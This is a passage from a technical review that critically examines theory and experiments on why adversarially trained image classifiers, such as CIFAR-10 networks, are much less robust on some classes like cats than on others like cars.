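With the weak coordinates, all four changes have the same sign as on CIFAR-10. The hard class also loses more standard accuracy and gains less robustness, as the cat class does. This agreement modestly supports the model, since the number and strength of the weak coordinates were free choices.

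The model's error ratios still do not match the CIFAR-10 results. In the calculation with weak coordinates, adversarial training multiplies the standard error of the easy class by 13 and that of the hard class by 27, so the ratio between them doubles. On CIFAR-10, the ratio between the errors for cats and cars hardly changed. The SVHN results are closer to the model, because the ratio between the errors for the worst and best digits grew.

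The theorems also assume that a hard class is one whose data are widely spread. Whether this is true of cats is an empirical question. A class can also be hard because it lies close to another class, but a model with only two classes cannot capture this, since the distance between them is the same for both and puts neither at a disadvantage.

### Training at a larger radius

Ma, Wang and Liu (2022), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, generalize the two-class model. They let the class centres lie at different distances from zero, let class +1 make up a share α of the data, and allow the training radius to differ from the test radius. Their Theorem 5.5 states that the variance of robust accuracy across the two classes grows with the training radius if class −1 is at least as spread out as class +1. For two classes, this variance is a quarter of the squared gap in robust accuracy.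 They offer the theorem as an explanation for experiments in which image classifiers trained at larger radii had higher average robustness and also more variance between classes.

The theorem assumes a linear classifier that minimizes the average adversarial error over the entire distribution, not just over a training sample. It also assumes that the training radius does not exceed the test radius, and its formulas contain a constant K described only as positive. To avoid confusion with the ratio of spreads above, this constant is written κ below. Setting the derivative of the average error to zero identifies it:

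$$\kappa=d\,\ln\frac{\alpha\,\sigma_-}{(1-\alpha)\,\sigma_+}$$

If the two classes are equally spread out, κ reduces to d times the logarithm of the ratio of class frequencies, which is positive only when class +1 is more common. If the frequencies are also equal, κ is zero and both classes have the same robust error at every radius, so the variance between their errors stays at zero.

Ma and colleagues use the equal-spread case to explain their experiments, arguing that adversarial training sacrifices the more vulnerable class to improve the average. But in that case the class is more vulnerable because it is rarer, and all classes in CIFAR-10 have the same number of images. Only the unequal-spread case could apply to CIFAR-10.

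Other theoretical work confirms that class frequency matters. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) derives the best robust classifier for two Gaussian classes of the same shape and proves that no nonlinear classifier can do better. The best classifier's intercept, the constant added to the weighted sum, is half the logarithm of the frequency ratio at every attack radius. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) reaches a matching result for attacks limited by the ℓ2 norm. The best ordinary classifier is also the best robust one if two such classes are equally common; otherwise, the two classifiers have different boundaries.

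The size of the movement follows from the same equations. For classes with equal spread σ, the best threshold on the sum of the coordinates is displaced from the midpoint, towards the rarer class, by

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,\ln\big(\alpha/(1-\alpha)\big)}{\mu_++\mu_--2\varepsilon}$$

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the distances of the two centres from zero in each coordinate and ε is the training radius. The denominator shrinks as the radius grows, so the threshold moves further into the rare class. Suppose that both variances in the two-dimensional example are 1 and that one class has 90% of the data. Training at a radius of 0.5 then moves the threshold from 0.55 to 0.73 units off the midpoint and raises the rare class's standard error from 0.73% to 1.04%, by calculation. The common class's error falls from 0.06% to 0.04%. This mechanism may matter for unbalanced data such as traffic signs, but it cannot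 produce the disparity on balanced benchmarks.

The unequal-spread case of Theorem 5.5 needs an additional condition. As the training radius grows, the robust error of the wider class rises and that of the compact class falls. This increases the variance only if the wider class is already the less robust one, and with light training it may not be. The two-dimensional example satisfies every stated assumption of the theorem. With the test radius fixed at 0.5, the calculation gives:

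| Training radius | Robust error, hard class (%) | Robust error, easy class (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.74 | 4.25 | −0.51 |
| 0.12 | 3.94 | 3.94 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 4.68 | 3.06 | +1.62 |

The variance falls to zero before it rises, so weak adversarial training makes these classes more equally robust. The theorem holds once the training radius is past the crossing point. This condition matters little for networks like those of Xu and colleagues, where the hard classes are clearly less robust, but it means that theory alone does not guarantee that the variance rises steadily from natural training onwards.

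Ma and colleagues also present the result of Xu and colleagues as the special case in which the test radius is zero. This case violates their own assumption that the training radius is no larger than the test radius. The algebra still holds, because the class errors can be calculated for any pair of radii below η, and at a test radius of zero the wider class starts out with the higher error, as the extra condition requires.

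### A class between two others

In a two-class model, a class can be hard because it has more spread or fewer examples. With three classes, a class can also be hard because it lies between the other two. Dobriban and colleagues consider three classes on a line, centred at −μ, 0 and μ, each with variance 1. The middle class has 30% of the data and each outer class has 35%. The best ordinary classifier assigns an interval around zero to the middle class, but a classifier that never predicts the middle class has a lower robust error.

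An attack succeeds on any point within ε of a boundary. The middle class has two boundaries, so it loses points on both sides, and each outer class also loses points near its boundary with the middle class. If the classifier never predicts the middle class, the only boundary is at zero, where the outer classes have relatively few points. The classifier then gets every point in the middle class wrong but is much more robust on the outer classes.

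The result does not depend on the slight shortage of data from the middle class. Suppose all three classes are equally common and their centres are at −2, 0 and 2. A calculation restricted to classifiers that divide the line into intervals gives the following accuracies below and above a critical radius of about 0.41.

| Class | Standard accuracy, just below (%) | Robust accuracy, just below (%) | Standard accuracy, just above (%) | Robust accuracy, just above (%) |
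|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle class | 68 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Each outer class | 84 | 72 | 98 | 94 |

Average robust accuracy is about 63% on both sides of the jump, so the average doesn't show that the classifier has stopped predicting one class. Dobriban and colleagues proved that a small change in the parameters can make the best classifier jump in this way. They found no such jumps with two classes, or with three classes and no attacker.

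These three classes have equal spread and frequency, so the middle one is weaker only because it has a neighbour on each side. This resembles a cat class among dogs, deer and frogs more closely than the two-class models do, but it is still a one-dimensional problem. In an image classifier with thousands of inputs, a class can have several close neighbours or none. Adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 do worse on cats, but they still predict that class.

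### From linear classifiers to deep networks

Theoretical work on deep networks has focused more on narrowing the disparity or limiting the worst class's error than on explaining the disparity's cause. Zhao and colleagues studied soft training labels, which spread some of the probability over the incorrect classes instead of putting it all on the correct one. Smoother labels spread more of it, and sharper labels less. For one hard and one easy class, they prove that sharper labels for the hard class and smoother labels for the easy one lead to a smaller gap in error than equally smooth labels for both. Their argument uses earlier theoretical work to extend the behaviour of a two-class linear classifier to deep networks, so it shares the linear model's limitations.

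Another approach bounds the weakest class's error on new images using quantities computed from the training set. The Gaussian models leave out the difference between training and test images because their classifiers know the full distribution. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that in real networks, the class with the lowest robust accuracy can differ between the training and test images.

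Li and Liu (2023), in *WAT*, proved an early bound of this kind. For C equally common classes, N training images and a loss between 0 and B, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$R_{\text{worst}}\;\le\;\hat R_{\text{worst}}+2B\max_c \mathfrak{R}_c+3B\sqrt{\frac{C\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

The left side is the expected loss of the worst class under attack, and the first term on the right is the same quantity on the training images. The second term contains the Rademacher complexity of the model family on each class, which measures how well the family can fit random noise on that class's images. The last term accounts for random variation in which training images were drawn.

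The number of classes appears in the last term because each class has N/C images. With B = 1 and 95% confidence, the term is about 0.06 on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 on CIFAR-100, both of which have 50,000 training images. For a guarantee on the average over all images, it would be only about 0.02. The worst class is therefore harder to certify than the average even before counting the complexity term, which can be large for networks flexible enough to memorize their training data.

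Jin and colleagues bound the worst class through the confusion matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the share of class j that the model labels as class i under attack, with zeros on the diagonal. Each column therefore adds up to the robust error of one class, and the largest column sum, written ‖·‖₁, is the worst-class error. Their Proposition 3.1 has the form

$$\|\mathcal C_{\text{new}}\|_1\;\le\;\nu\,\|\mathcal C_{\text{train},\gamma}\|_2+\mathcal O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\nu^2 C}{(m-8C)\,\gamma^2}\Big[\Psi+\ln\frac{nm}{\delta}\Big]}\right)$$

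Here m is the number of training images in the smallest class and n is the number of layers. In the matrix for the training images, an answer counts as wrong unless the correct class leads by more than a margin γ. The matrix's spectral norm, ‖·‖₂, is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Ψ grows with the size of the inputs, the attack radius, the depth and width of the network, and the size of the network's weights.

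The proof uses a PAC-Bayesian argument, which starts from a classifier with randomly perturbed weights. It first bounds the difference between that classifier's average confusion matrices on new data and on the training data. A similar bound holds for the unperturbed network if small weight perturbations hardly change its outputs. Jin and colleagues then extend the bound to attacked inputs and convert the spectral norm into the largest column sum.

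The factor ν comes from that last conversion and can be as large as the square root of the number of classes, about 3.2 for ten classes. Jin and colleagues argue that it is close to 1 in practice, because it averaged 1.06 and never exceeded 1.16 over a million randomly generated matrices. Random matrices are a poor test, however, because ν is large precisely when one class fails far more than the rest. If only one of ten classes is ever misclassified, and its errors are spread evenly over the other nine, the spectral norm is a third of that class's error, so ν has to be 3.

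The second term is also too large for the bound to constrain an actual error rate, which cannot exceed 1. For a network with 18 layers of 512 units trained on CIFAR-10, the expression inside the 𝒪 works out to more than 160, even if the network separates the classes by the widest margin its weights allow. The bound would be informative only if the constant hidden by the notation were tiny. It also covers only ℓ2 attacks on plain layered networks, whereas most measurements of the disparity use ℓ∞ attacks on residual networks.

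Such a bound can still be used to choose what to reduce during training, and Jin and colleagues used it to build a penalty on the spectral norm. But it does not explain why networks are less robust on cats than on cars, because it applies to any network of the given form, whether or not the network was adversarially trained.

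## Experiments that vary the strength of training

Ma and colleagues devised their theorem on variance and training radius to explain a pattern they had found in real networks. They adversarially trained the residual networks ResNet18 and ResNet50 and a wide 32-layer network on CIFAR-10, each at radii of 4, 8, 12 and 16/255. They then attacked each one at radii of 16 and 20/255 with the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM), 20 steps of PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack.

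The table gives their results for ResNet18 at a test radius of 16/255. The variances are in squared percentage points, so the paper's 0.019 and 0.035 appear as 190 and 352.

| Training radius | Average under FGSM (%) | Variance under FGSM | Average under PGD (%) | Variance under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 29.0 | 190 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 8/255 | 39.0 | 234 | 11.2 | 50 |
| 12/255 | 42.0 | 312 | 19.4 | 98 |
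| 16/255 | 42.9 | 352 | 22.5 | 128 |

The average and the variance rise together at every step. Ma and colleagues conclude that average robustness trades off against robust fairness, and they report the same trend for the other two networks, for TRADES and for CIFAR-100. Later papers repeat the conclusion, and in 2024 Zhang and colleagues listed it among the empirical discoveries about robust fairness.

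Some of the figures for the wide network look like copying errors. For three of the four training radii, the paper lists the same average and variance under FGSM at 20/255 as under PGD at 16/255. If the FGSM figures were right, increasing the test radius from 16 to 20/255 would cut the accuracy of the network trained at 4/255 from 39.2% to 5.2%, whereas ResNet18's accuracy drops only from 29.0% to 21.7%. The calculations below therefore exclude the wide network.

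### How much of the rise is arithmetic

A ResNet18 trained at 4/255 classifies only 3.5% of images correctly under PGD at 16/255. When average accuracy is this close to zero, the variance between classes has to be small, and it would probably rise with the average even if training favoured no class.

The relative spread, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, removes part of this effect. ResNet18's average under PGD grew 6.4-fold between the smallest and largest training radius. An equal proportional gain in every class would have raised the variance about 40-fold, but it rose only about 13-fold. The table shows the relative spread for both residual networks at a test radius of 16/255.

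| Training radius | ResNet18, FGSM | ResNet50, FGSM | ResNet18, PGD | ResNet50, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 8/255 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 12/255 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 16/255 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Under PGD, the relative spread falls substantially in both networks. Under FGSM, it rises steadily in ResNet50. In ResNet18 under FGSM, the headline result, it falls and then partly rises again, so inequality by this measure is slightly lower at 16/255 than at 4/255.

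The CIFAR-100 results fit the trade-off claim even less well. As the training radius of ResNet18 rises from 4/255 to 16/255, its average accuracy under PGD at 16/255 rises from 1.8% to 9.0%, and the variance across classes rises from 19 to 112. But the relative spread halves, from 2.4 to 1.2. Under FGSM, the relative spread also falls, from 0.94 to 0.77.

Someone who cares about errors could reasonably divide the standard deviation by the mean robust error instead of using the relative spread. For ResNet18 under PGD, that ratio rises from 0.03 to 0.15. Relative to their means, accuracies have become more equal across classes while errors have become less equal, and the averages and variances can't settle which matters more.

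### Cats lose while ships gain

The figures for individual classes are better evidence because they do not depend on the choice of scale. Ma and colleagues report them for four classes, using ResNet50 under FGSM at 16/255. The last column shows the average for the other six classes, calculated from the paper's overall average.

| Training radius | Cat (%) | Deer (%) | Horse (%) | Ship (%) | Other six (%) |
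|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.0 | 17.5 | 39.9 | 34.2 | 30.9 |
| 8/255 | 10.9 | 16.7 | 49.6 | 53.5 | 41.1 |
| 12/255 | 8.9 | 13.7 | 50.4 | 60.4 | 43.5 |
| 16/255 | 7.8 | 13.7 | 51.4 | 62.4 | 46.2 |

Robust accuracy on cats falls by 4.2 percentage points, while accuracy on ships rises by 28.2. Cats started below ships, so the gap widens on any scale that preserves the order of accuracies. A floor effect cannot explain the result, because moving away from the floor would raise accuracy on cats too. This table is the basis for Ma and colleagues' claim that training sacrifices vulnerable classes.

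The trade-off between average robustness and robustness on cats also worsens as training gets stronger. Increasing the training perturbation bound from 4/255 to 8/255 raises average robust accuracy by 8.8 points and lowers robust accuracy on cats by 1.1 points. Increasing it again to 16/255 raises the average by only 3.5 points and lowers accuracy on cats by another 3.1.

With 1,000 test images per class, the drop on cats is about three times its sampling error and the drop on deer a little more than twice. Sampling error doesn't include variation between training runs, for which Ma and colleagues report no error bars. This variation could be important, because class accuracies tend to vary more than the average does, as *DAFA* (2024), a paper on a fairness method, notes. For this reason, *DAFA* averages each result over 15 sets of weights, taken from the last five epochs of three runs with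 different random seeds. Cat accuracy falls at each successive radius, which makes a fluke less likely, but a few repeated runs would show whether the drops are larger than the variation between runs.

The table also doesn't show why robust accuracy on cats fell. Larger training radii usually lower standard accuracy, which raises robust error. Strongly trained networks may have become worse at recognizing unperturbed cat images, or more of those images may lie close to the decision boundary. Standard accuracy by class at each radius would help distinguish these explanations.

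### A weak attack at a large radius

The use of FGSM raises a more serious doubt about the 12.0% on cats, which is likely to be a large overestimate. ResNet50 trained at 4/255 scores 28.9% under FGSM at 16/255 but only 3.3% under PGD at the same radius, so PGD defeats almost nine tenths of the images that the model classifies correctly under FGSM.

Average accuracy under PGD was 3.3% after training at 4/255. If cats were no more robust than the average class, their accuracy under PGD cannot have dropped by 4.2 points from that level. It may have fallen slightly, stayed level or risen. Part of the reported decline could have arisen because FGSM overestimated robustness less after training at larger radii. Ma and colleagues do not publish the per-class PGD accuracies that would show whether this happened.

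FGSM also overstates robustness in newer experiments. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) tested a naturally trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. The network's accuracy was 21.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under both PGD and AutoAttack. Testing this undefended network with FGSM alone would suggest that it has some robustness, and would probably show a disparity between classes.

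### The missing test at 8/255

Ma and colleagues never tested at 8/255, the usual radius on CIFAR-10. Their test radii were always at least as large as their training radii, as their theorem requires, so the network with the strongest training was also the one trained closest to the test radius. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* found that each of its adversarially trained networks did best at the test radius that matched its training and clearly worse away from it. A network trained at 4/255 and attacked at 16/255 is therefore a poor stand-in for one that somebody would deploy against attacks of that size.

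Training at a larger radius adds little average robustness at 8/255. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks at 1.1 and 1.2 times the usual radius (8.8/255 and 9.6/255) and tested them at 8/255. Ordinary adversarial training improved marginally and closed some of its gap to TRADES. TRADES did not improve in the same way, possibly because its penalty already balances robustness against standard accuracy. There is therefore little average gain to weigh against any increase in class disparity. A larger radius could still harm performance on cats at 8/255, but these results are averages over all classes and cannot show this.

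The obvious replication would be to train several copies of one network at different radii between 4/255 and 12/255, then measure each class's robust accuracy with AutoAttack at 8/255. No such study appears to be public, although it would require only modest computation by current standards.

CIFAR-100 would be a poor dataset for finding classes that lose robustness. In *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (2023), an adversarially trained network had an average robust accuracy of 28% on that dataset and 0% on its worst class. Accuracy on that class cannot fall further, so any gain on other classes widens the gap without a loss on the worst one.

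### A trade-off or one path among several

Even if larger radii always raised the variance, that would only describe the effect of changing one setting. A strict trade-off would also require that no other change could reduce the disparity at the same average robustness.

Results from Ma and colleagues' own remedy are evidence against a strict trade-off. The remedy adds the variance of the class losses to the training objective, which penalizes unequal losses across classes. For ResNet18 trained and attacked with PGD at 16/255, this lowered the variance of robust accuracy from 128 to 106, while the average went from 22.5% to 22.8%. The gain is moderate and reported without error bars, but the direction was nearly the same in every comparison on CIFAR-10. Zhi and colleagues' method had the lowest variance of those they compared under all three attacks, including AutoAttack. It considerably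 improved robustness on cats and deer but slightly reduced it on some strong classes.

### A heavier penalty at the same radius

Raising β, the weight that TRADES puts on robustness, also strengthens training without changing the radius. Xu and colleagues compared β = 1 with β = 6 on what appears to be SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits. The accuracies below are 100 minus the errors they report.

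| | β = 1 | β = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average robust accuracy (%) | 51.9 | 57.3 |
| Worst-class robust accuracy (%) | 26.7 | 29.4 |
| Gap (points) | 25.2 | 27.9 |
| Worst class divided by average | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The gap widened by 2.7 points, but the worst class's robustness improved and stayed the same fraction of the average. These figures don't suggest that robustness was sacrificed. Error did rise on unaltered images, from 19.6% to 23.1% for the worst class and from 8.0% to 10.6% on average.

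### Longer training

The effect of training length is harder to separate from other changes. Tian and colleagues tracked class accuracies across the epochs of adversarial training on six datasets, and on ImageNet the gap between classes grew until the end of training. They attribute this growth to a three-stage training method, so the result does not isolate the effect of training length. Average robustness also rises during training, so the floor problem applies here too.

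Overfitting is one possible reason why long training at a large radius could harm weak classes. An overfitted network keeps improving on attacked training images while its robustness on new images declines. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) traces the decline to the later phase of training, when the network starts to fit the hardest attacked images. Its theoretical analysis gives a lower bound that grows with both image difficulty and attack radius, and concludes that each makes overfitting more severe.

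If many of those hard images are of cats, the cat class could lose the most accuracy from training at 16/255. Ma and colleagues trained for 120 epochs and cut the learning rate at epochs 60 and 80, which leaves plenty of time for this to happen. But the 2021 study sorted individual images by difficulty and did not compare classes. A direct test of the explanation would compare accuracy on cats at an early checkpoint and at the end of training, for each radius.

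### Larger networks

Larger networks tend to be more robust on average, and limited evidence suggests that their weak classes are more robust too. Of the 17 CIFAR-10 models in *GF-Score*, three have labels that suggest they come from the same research group and were trained with a similar method. One is an 18-layer network, and the other two are wide networks with 28 and 70 layers. The table gives their scores.

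| Model | Average | Cat | Car | Range | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi_R18 | 0.302 | 0.121 | 0.447 | 0.326 | 0.193 |
| Rebuffi_28_ddpm | 0.352 | 0.144 | 0.502 | 0.359 | 0.191 |
| Rebuffi_70_ddpm | 0.381 | 0.166 | 0.527 | 0.360 | 0.178 |

From the smallest network to the largest, the confidence score rises by 37% for cats and by 18% for cars. The gap between them still widens, because cars started from a much higher score and so gained more in absolute terms. Confidence scores are only indirect evidence about attacks.

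The attack results of Xu and colleagues show the same pattern for cats, whose robust error was 5.5 points lower in the wider network, compared with about 2 points lower on average. Error on frogs was higher in the wider network, so a larger network does not protect every class better.

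## Experiments that vary the classes and the images

Some experiments change the classes or the images, rather than keeping the ten CIFAR-10 classes and increasing the radius, the penalty or the size of the network. Most of them test whether the cat class has low robustness because cats resemble dogs and the other animals in the dataset, which is one explanation for the disparity.

### What attacked cats turn into

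A confusion matrix lists, for each true class, how often a network predicts each class. Tian and colleagues published the full row for cats. They tested a network trained with TRADES on all 1,000 cat test images, first unaltered and then perturbed by their temperature-scaled version of PGD.

| Network's answer | Unaltered cats | Attacked cats |
|---|---|---|
| Cat (correct) | 710 | 262 |
| Dog | 88 | 254 |
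| Frog | 64 | 139 |
| Deer | 38 | 113 |
| Bird | 43 | 82 |
| Horse | 15 | 53 |
| Airplane | 18 | 34 |
| Truck | 14 | 33 |
| Car | 4 | 16 |
| Ship | 6 | 14 |

Under attack, the network predicts another animal in 641 of its 738 errors (87%), although only five of the nine possible wrong answers are animals. Without an attack, the share is 86%. The attack produces two and a half times as many errors but hardly changes the split between animals and vehicles.

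Other datasets show the same grouping. Tian and colleagues found that the digits 6 and 8 in SVHN were often misclassified as each other, while dogs and trucks in STL-10 almost never were. In CIFAR-100, whose classes form 20 groups of five related ones, Benz and colleagues found that the classes in the "people" group were mostly confused with each other and hardly ever with reptiles. More recently, Zhi and colleagues mapped a naturally trained network's internal features in two dimensions. On this map, cats lie close to dogs, birds and deer and far from cars and trucks. They propose these unequal distances as a potential cause of the disparity, though they note that such maps can distort the distances between classes.

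These results do not establish that the cat class is less robust because cats resemble another class. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, so it pushes an image into whichever class is easiest to reach. Even if a class were weak for some other reason, the model would therefore still mistake its images for the most similar class.

Blaming dogs for the low robustness of cats has a further difficulty, because both groups found their confusion matrices roughly symmetric, with about as many dogs misclassified as cats as the reverse. Equal confusion adds the same number of errors to both classes, yet dogs were 13 to 17 points more robust than cats in the PGD and TRADES networks of Tian and colleagues. Either more cats than dogs are mistaken for other classes, such as frogs and deer, or cats are mistaken for dogs somewhat more often than the reverse. The Gaussian model, in which a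 hard class has more spread, predicts such unequal confusion. In the worked example, the hard class lost about one and a half times as many points as the easy one after adversarial training.

### Retraining without dogs

Tian and colleagues then deleted one class at a time from the training data, retrained the network, and checked whether images that an attack had previously pushed into the deleted class now resisted the attack. They had reason to doubt this, since several decision boundaries usually lie within the attacker's reach and the attack might push the image into another class instead.

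Of 200 cat images that the original network had labelled as dogs under attack, 119 became robust once the dog class was removed. Dog seems to have been the only class that an attack could move those images into. The other 81 were probably close to a second class as well. Cars and trucks formed a similar pair, as did airplanes and ships.

The experiment lacks a control, however. Two networks trained on identical data will disagree about some images near a decision boundary, so a few of the 200 cats might have recovered after retraining with all ten classes. Removing any class also makes the problem easier. Tian and colleagues could have measured both effects together by removing trucks and counting how many of the same 200 cats recovered, but they counted an image only when the deleted class was the one it had been mistaken for.

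Even taken at face value, the result leaves most of the robustness gap between cats and cars unexplained. That gap is around 50 percentage points in these networks, and the 119 cats are 11.9% of the cat test images. Deleting dogs would therefore close about a quarter of the gap, if no other cats lost their robustness in the retraining.

### The same cats among animals and among vehicles

*DAFA* used TRADES to train two networks, each on five CIFAR-10 classes, so neither task was easier merely because it had fewer classes. The first network learned cats, dogs, horses, deer and birds, and the second learned cats, airplanes, ships, trucks and cars. Under a strong automated attack, cats had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes in the first network and the highest in the second.

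The cat images were the same both times, so variation within the class cannot explain the change in rank. This experiment gives the clearest evidence that a class's robustness depends on the other classes in the task.

But this result does not show whether cats are also harder to classify regardless of the other classes. Cars resemble trucks, and airplanes share their plain backgrounds with ships, so any animal placed among the four vehicles might score highest. The second task could be repeated with dogs, horses or birds in place of cats. If cats scored lower among vehicles than the other animals did, a cause within the class would be more plausible.

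Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) also varied the similarity of the classes in a task and report in *Interpretable but Fragile?* that robustness depended strongly on it. They altered images through an image generator, changing either its random input or attributes of the object, and compared ordinary classifiers with ones that first predict human-readable concepts. Their result suggests that class similarity affects robustness to more than pixel attacks, but it provides little evidence about adversarial training.

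A second experiment in *DAFA* comes closer to separating resemblance from difficulty. It pairs birds with deer, horses or trucks, one at a time. These three classes had nearly identical accuracies in two-class tasks that paired them with each other, so they seem about equally difficult. They differ in their distance from birds, with deer the closest and trucks the farthest.

Accuracy on birds rose with distance, both in naturally trained networks and in TRADES networks under PGD. The gap between birds and the other class shrank, as did the extra disparity in the robust setting. This fits the explanation well, but the test is small. Three classes have six possible orders, so a random order would match the predicted one a sixth of the time. The several outcomes that agree with the prediction are also not independent.

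### Distance and spread

*DAFA* supports these experiments with a version of the two-class Gaussian model. It keeps one class more spread out than the other, as Xu and colleagues did, but lets the distance between them vary. Let g be half the distance between the two centres in each coordinate, and let D(g) be the gap in error between the wide class and the compact one under the best linear classifier. Since adversarial training at radius ε again amounts to natural training at a half-distance of g − ε, the disparity it adds is

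$$D(g-\varepsilon)-D(g)$$

Theorem 2 in *DAFA* states that D falls as the distance between the classes grows. A corollary states that this decline slows with distance if the classes are already well separated. Together they imply that adversarial training adds more disparity between close classes than between distant ones.

The table gives the gaps, in percentage points, for the earlier two-dimensional example, with variances of 2 and 1 and a radius of 0.5. The first gap is in standard error after natural training, and the second is in robust error after adversarial training.

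| Half-distance g | Gap, natural training | Gap, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.62 | 5.66 |
| 2.0 | 0.37 | 1.62 |
| 2.5 | 0.06 | 0.37 |

Adversarial training widens the gap by about 4 points for the closest classes and 0.3 points for the most distant ones. The relative increase is larger for the most distant classes, where the gap grows almost sixfold, compared with 3.5-fold for the closest.

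In this model, though, closeness between the classes only magnifies a disparity caused by their difference in spread. Position alone can make a class weak only if there is a third class, as in the example by Dobriban and colleagues.

To compare the two factors in real networks, *DAFA* measures both in the penultimate layer, whose output is the list of features from which the last layer calculates the class scores. With h(x) for the features of image x and N_c for the number of images in class c, the centre and variance of the class are

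$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_i h(x_{i,c}),\qquad \sigma_c^2=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_i \lVert h(x_{i,c})-\mu_c\rVert^2$$

*DAFA* measures the distance between two classes as the distance between their centres, and scores each class by its average distance from the other nine. In TRADES networks on CIFAR-10, classes with a larger average distance tended to have higher robust accuracy, while variance had no apparent relationship with it. *DAFA* concludes that distance matters more than variance in making a class difficult under attack.

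The correlation with feature distance is weaker evidence than the experiments with chosen classes, because training produces the features. A network that fails to separate cats from other animals, for whatever reason, will tend to place their features close together, so the small distance may be another sign of the failure rather than its cause. Measuring distances in a separate network would reduce this problem, but would not remove it if both networks separate the same classes poorly.

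The lack of correlation with variance does not refute the Gaussian models either. With only ten classes, a measured correlation of zero has a 95% interval of about −0.63 to 0.63, so a moderate relationship could easily be missed. Those models also describe the spread of the inputs, whereas *DAFA* measures the spread of features that a network has already learned to pull together. Finally, the models' predictions depend on distance relative to spread, which plotting distance and spread separately against accuracy could miss.

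### How this differs from imbalanced data

Benz and colleagues compared weak classes under adversarial training with rare classes in imbalanced data, and expected remedies for one to help with the other because both have low accuracy. *DAFA* objects that the misclassified images end up in different classes. A network trained on imbalanced data assigns images of rare classes to frequent ones, while errors under adversarial training on balanced data go to similar classes.

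The row for cats is consistent with this. Only 16 of the 738 misclassified cats were mistaken for cars, the most robust class, while 254 were mistaken for dogs, which are less robust than average. If networks generally favoured easy classes as they favour frequent ones, they should have classified far more cats as vehicles.

The distinction matters for designing remedies. A method that restrains training on strong classes, as one would for frequent classes, mostly changes decision boundaries that few attacked cat images cross. In an imbalanced dataset, a model could misclassify images from a rare class as frequent classes as well as similar ones.

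### Changing the background

Removing or replacing a class changes the whole task. Tian and colleagues also tried keeping the same classes and changing what those classes have in common. They suspected that backgrounds mattered because robust accuracy is much higher on MNIST, where every digit has the same plain background, than on CIFAR-10.

In one experiment, the MNIST digits had coloured backgrounds in both the training and the test images. Some digits shared a colour, such as the twos and threes, while others did not, such as the twos and fives. Under natural training, the backgrounds had almost no effect on accuracy. After adversarial training, the network misclassified attacked digits as other digits with the same background, and the confusions matched the shared colours completely. The backgrounds had much less influence on unattacked images.

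This experiment kept the digit shapes and the number of classes the same, so it shows more directly than the removal experiment that shared appearance can determine which class the network assigns to attacked images. It does not show that shared appearance makes one class less robust than another.

Tian and colleagues also used an unusually large radius, training and testing at 0.5 of the pixel range instead of their usual 0.3 for MNIST, to make the relations between classes easier to see. At 0.5, an attacker can turn black and white pixels into the same mid-grey, so a network can't reliably classify an ordinary digit by its shape. Training at this radius would therefore encourage the network to rely on any other difference between the classes. The background could have considerably less influence at ordinary radii.

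For CIFAR-10, they first ranked the cat test images by the network's confidence in the correct class under attack, and noticed that the most robust images had pure white backgrounds. When they replaced the background of one vulnerable cat image with white, the image became robust. Doing the same to all 1,000 cat images raised robust accuracy on them from 26.2% to 40.3%. Accuracy without an attack rose much less, from 71.0% to 74.2%.

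The gain is far larger than sampling error, and the row for cats suggests where it came from. The number of attacked cats labelled as dogs fell from 254 to 136 and the number labelled as deer fell from 113 to 80, while the number labelled as airplanes rose from 34 to 76. A plausible explanation is that the network associates ordinary backgrounds with other animals photographed in similar places, and blank backgrounds with aircraft against an empty sky.

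However, a white background not only removes a resemblance but also removes clutter, sharpens the outline and simplifies the image, any of which could help the network. Tian and colleagues also chose white after looking at the test images and applied it only to cats. If the network had learned to associate white with cats, robust accuracy on cats would rise simply because the network was more likely to output "cat".

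Putting dogs on white as well would distinguish these possibilities. If the network associates white with cats, it would misclassify attacked dogs as cats more often. If the simpler image or clearer outline were responsible, dogs should become more robust too. The background does not account for all of the cats' weakness, since cats on white were still about half as robust as ordinary photographs of cars, which the same TRADES network classified correctly 80.0% of the time under the same attack.

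### Robust and non-robust features

Benz and colleagues asked whether the disparity comes from a particular kind of information in the images. They drew on a 2019 proposal by Ilyas and colleagues that images contain both robust and non-robust features. Robust features still indicate the right class after a small attack. Non-robust features help to classify ordinary images, but an attacker can easily reverse them. Adversarial training makes a network rely on robust features, so if cats, for example, had many non-robust features and few robust ones, the training would reduce accuracy on cats more than on other classes.

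Benz and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to generate images containing mainly robust features, and a naturally trained one to generate images containing mainly non-robust features. They then trained an 18-layer network on each set. Accuracy differed between classes in both cases, and they concluded that the robustness of the features has no significant influence on which classes the network classifies accurately.

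This makes it unlikely that the disparity in accuracy comes from only one kind of feature. It is weaker evidence about robustness, because the comparison covers the two networks' accuracy, not their resistance to attack. The generated images may also reflect a disparity already present in the networks that produced them. Both of those networks were probably already worse at recognizing cats, and a network that cannot separate cats from dogs well is likely to generate images in which the difference is faint.

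### Features that classes share

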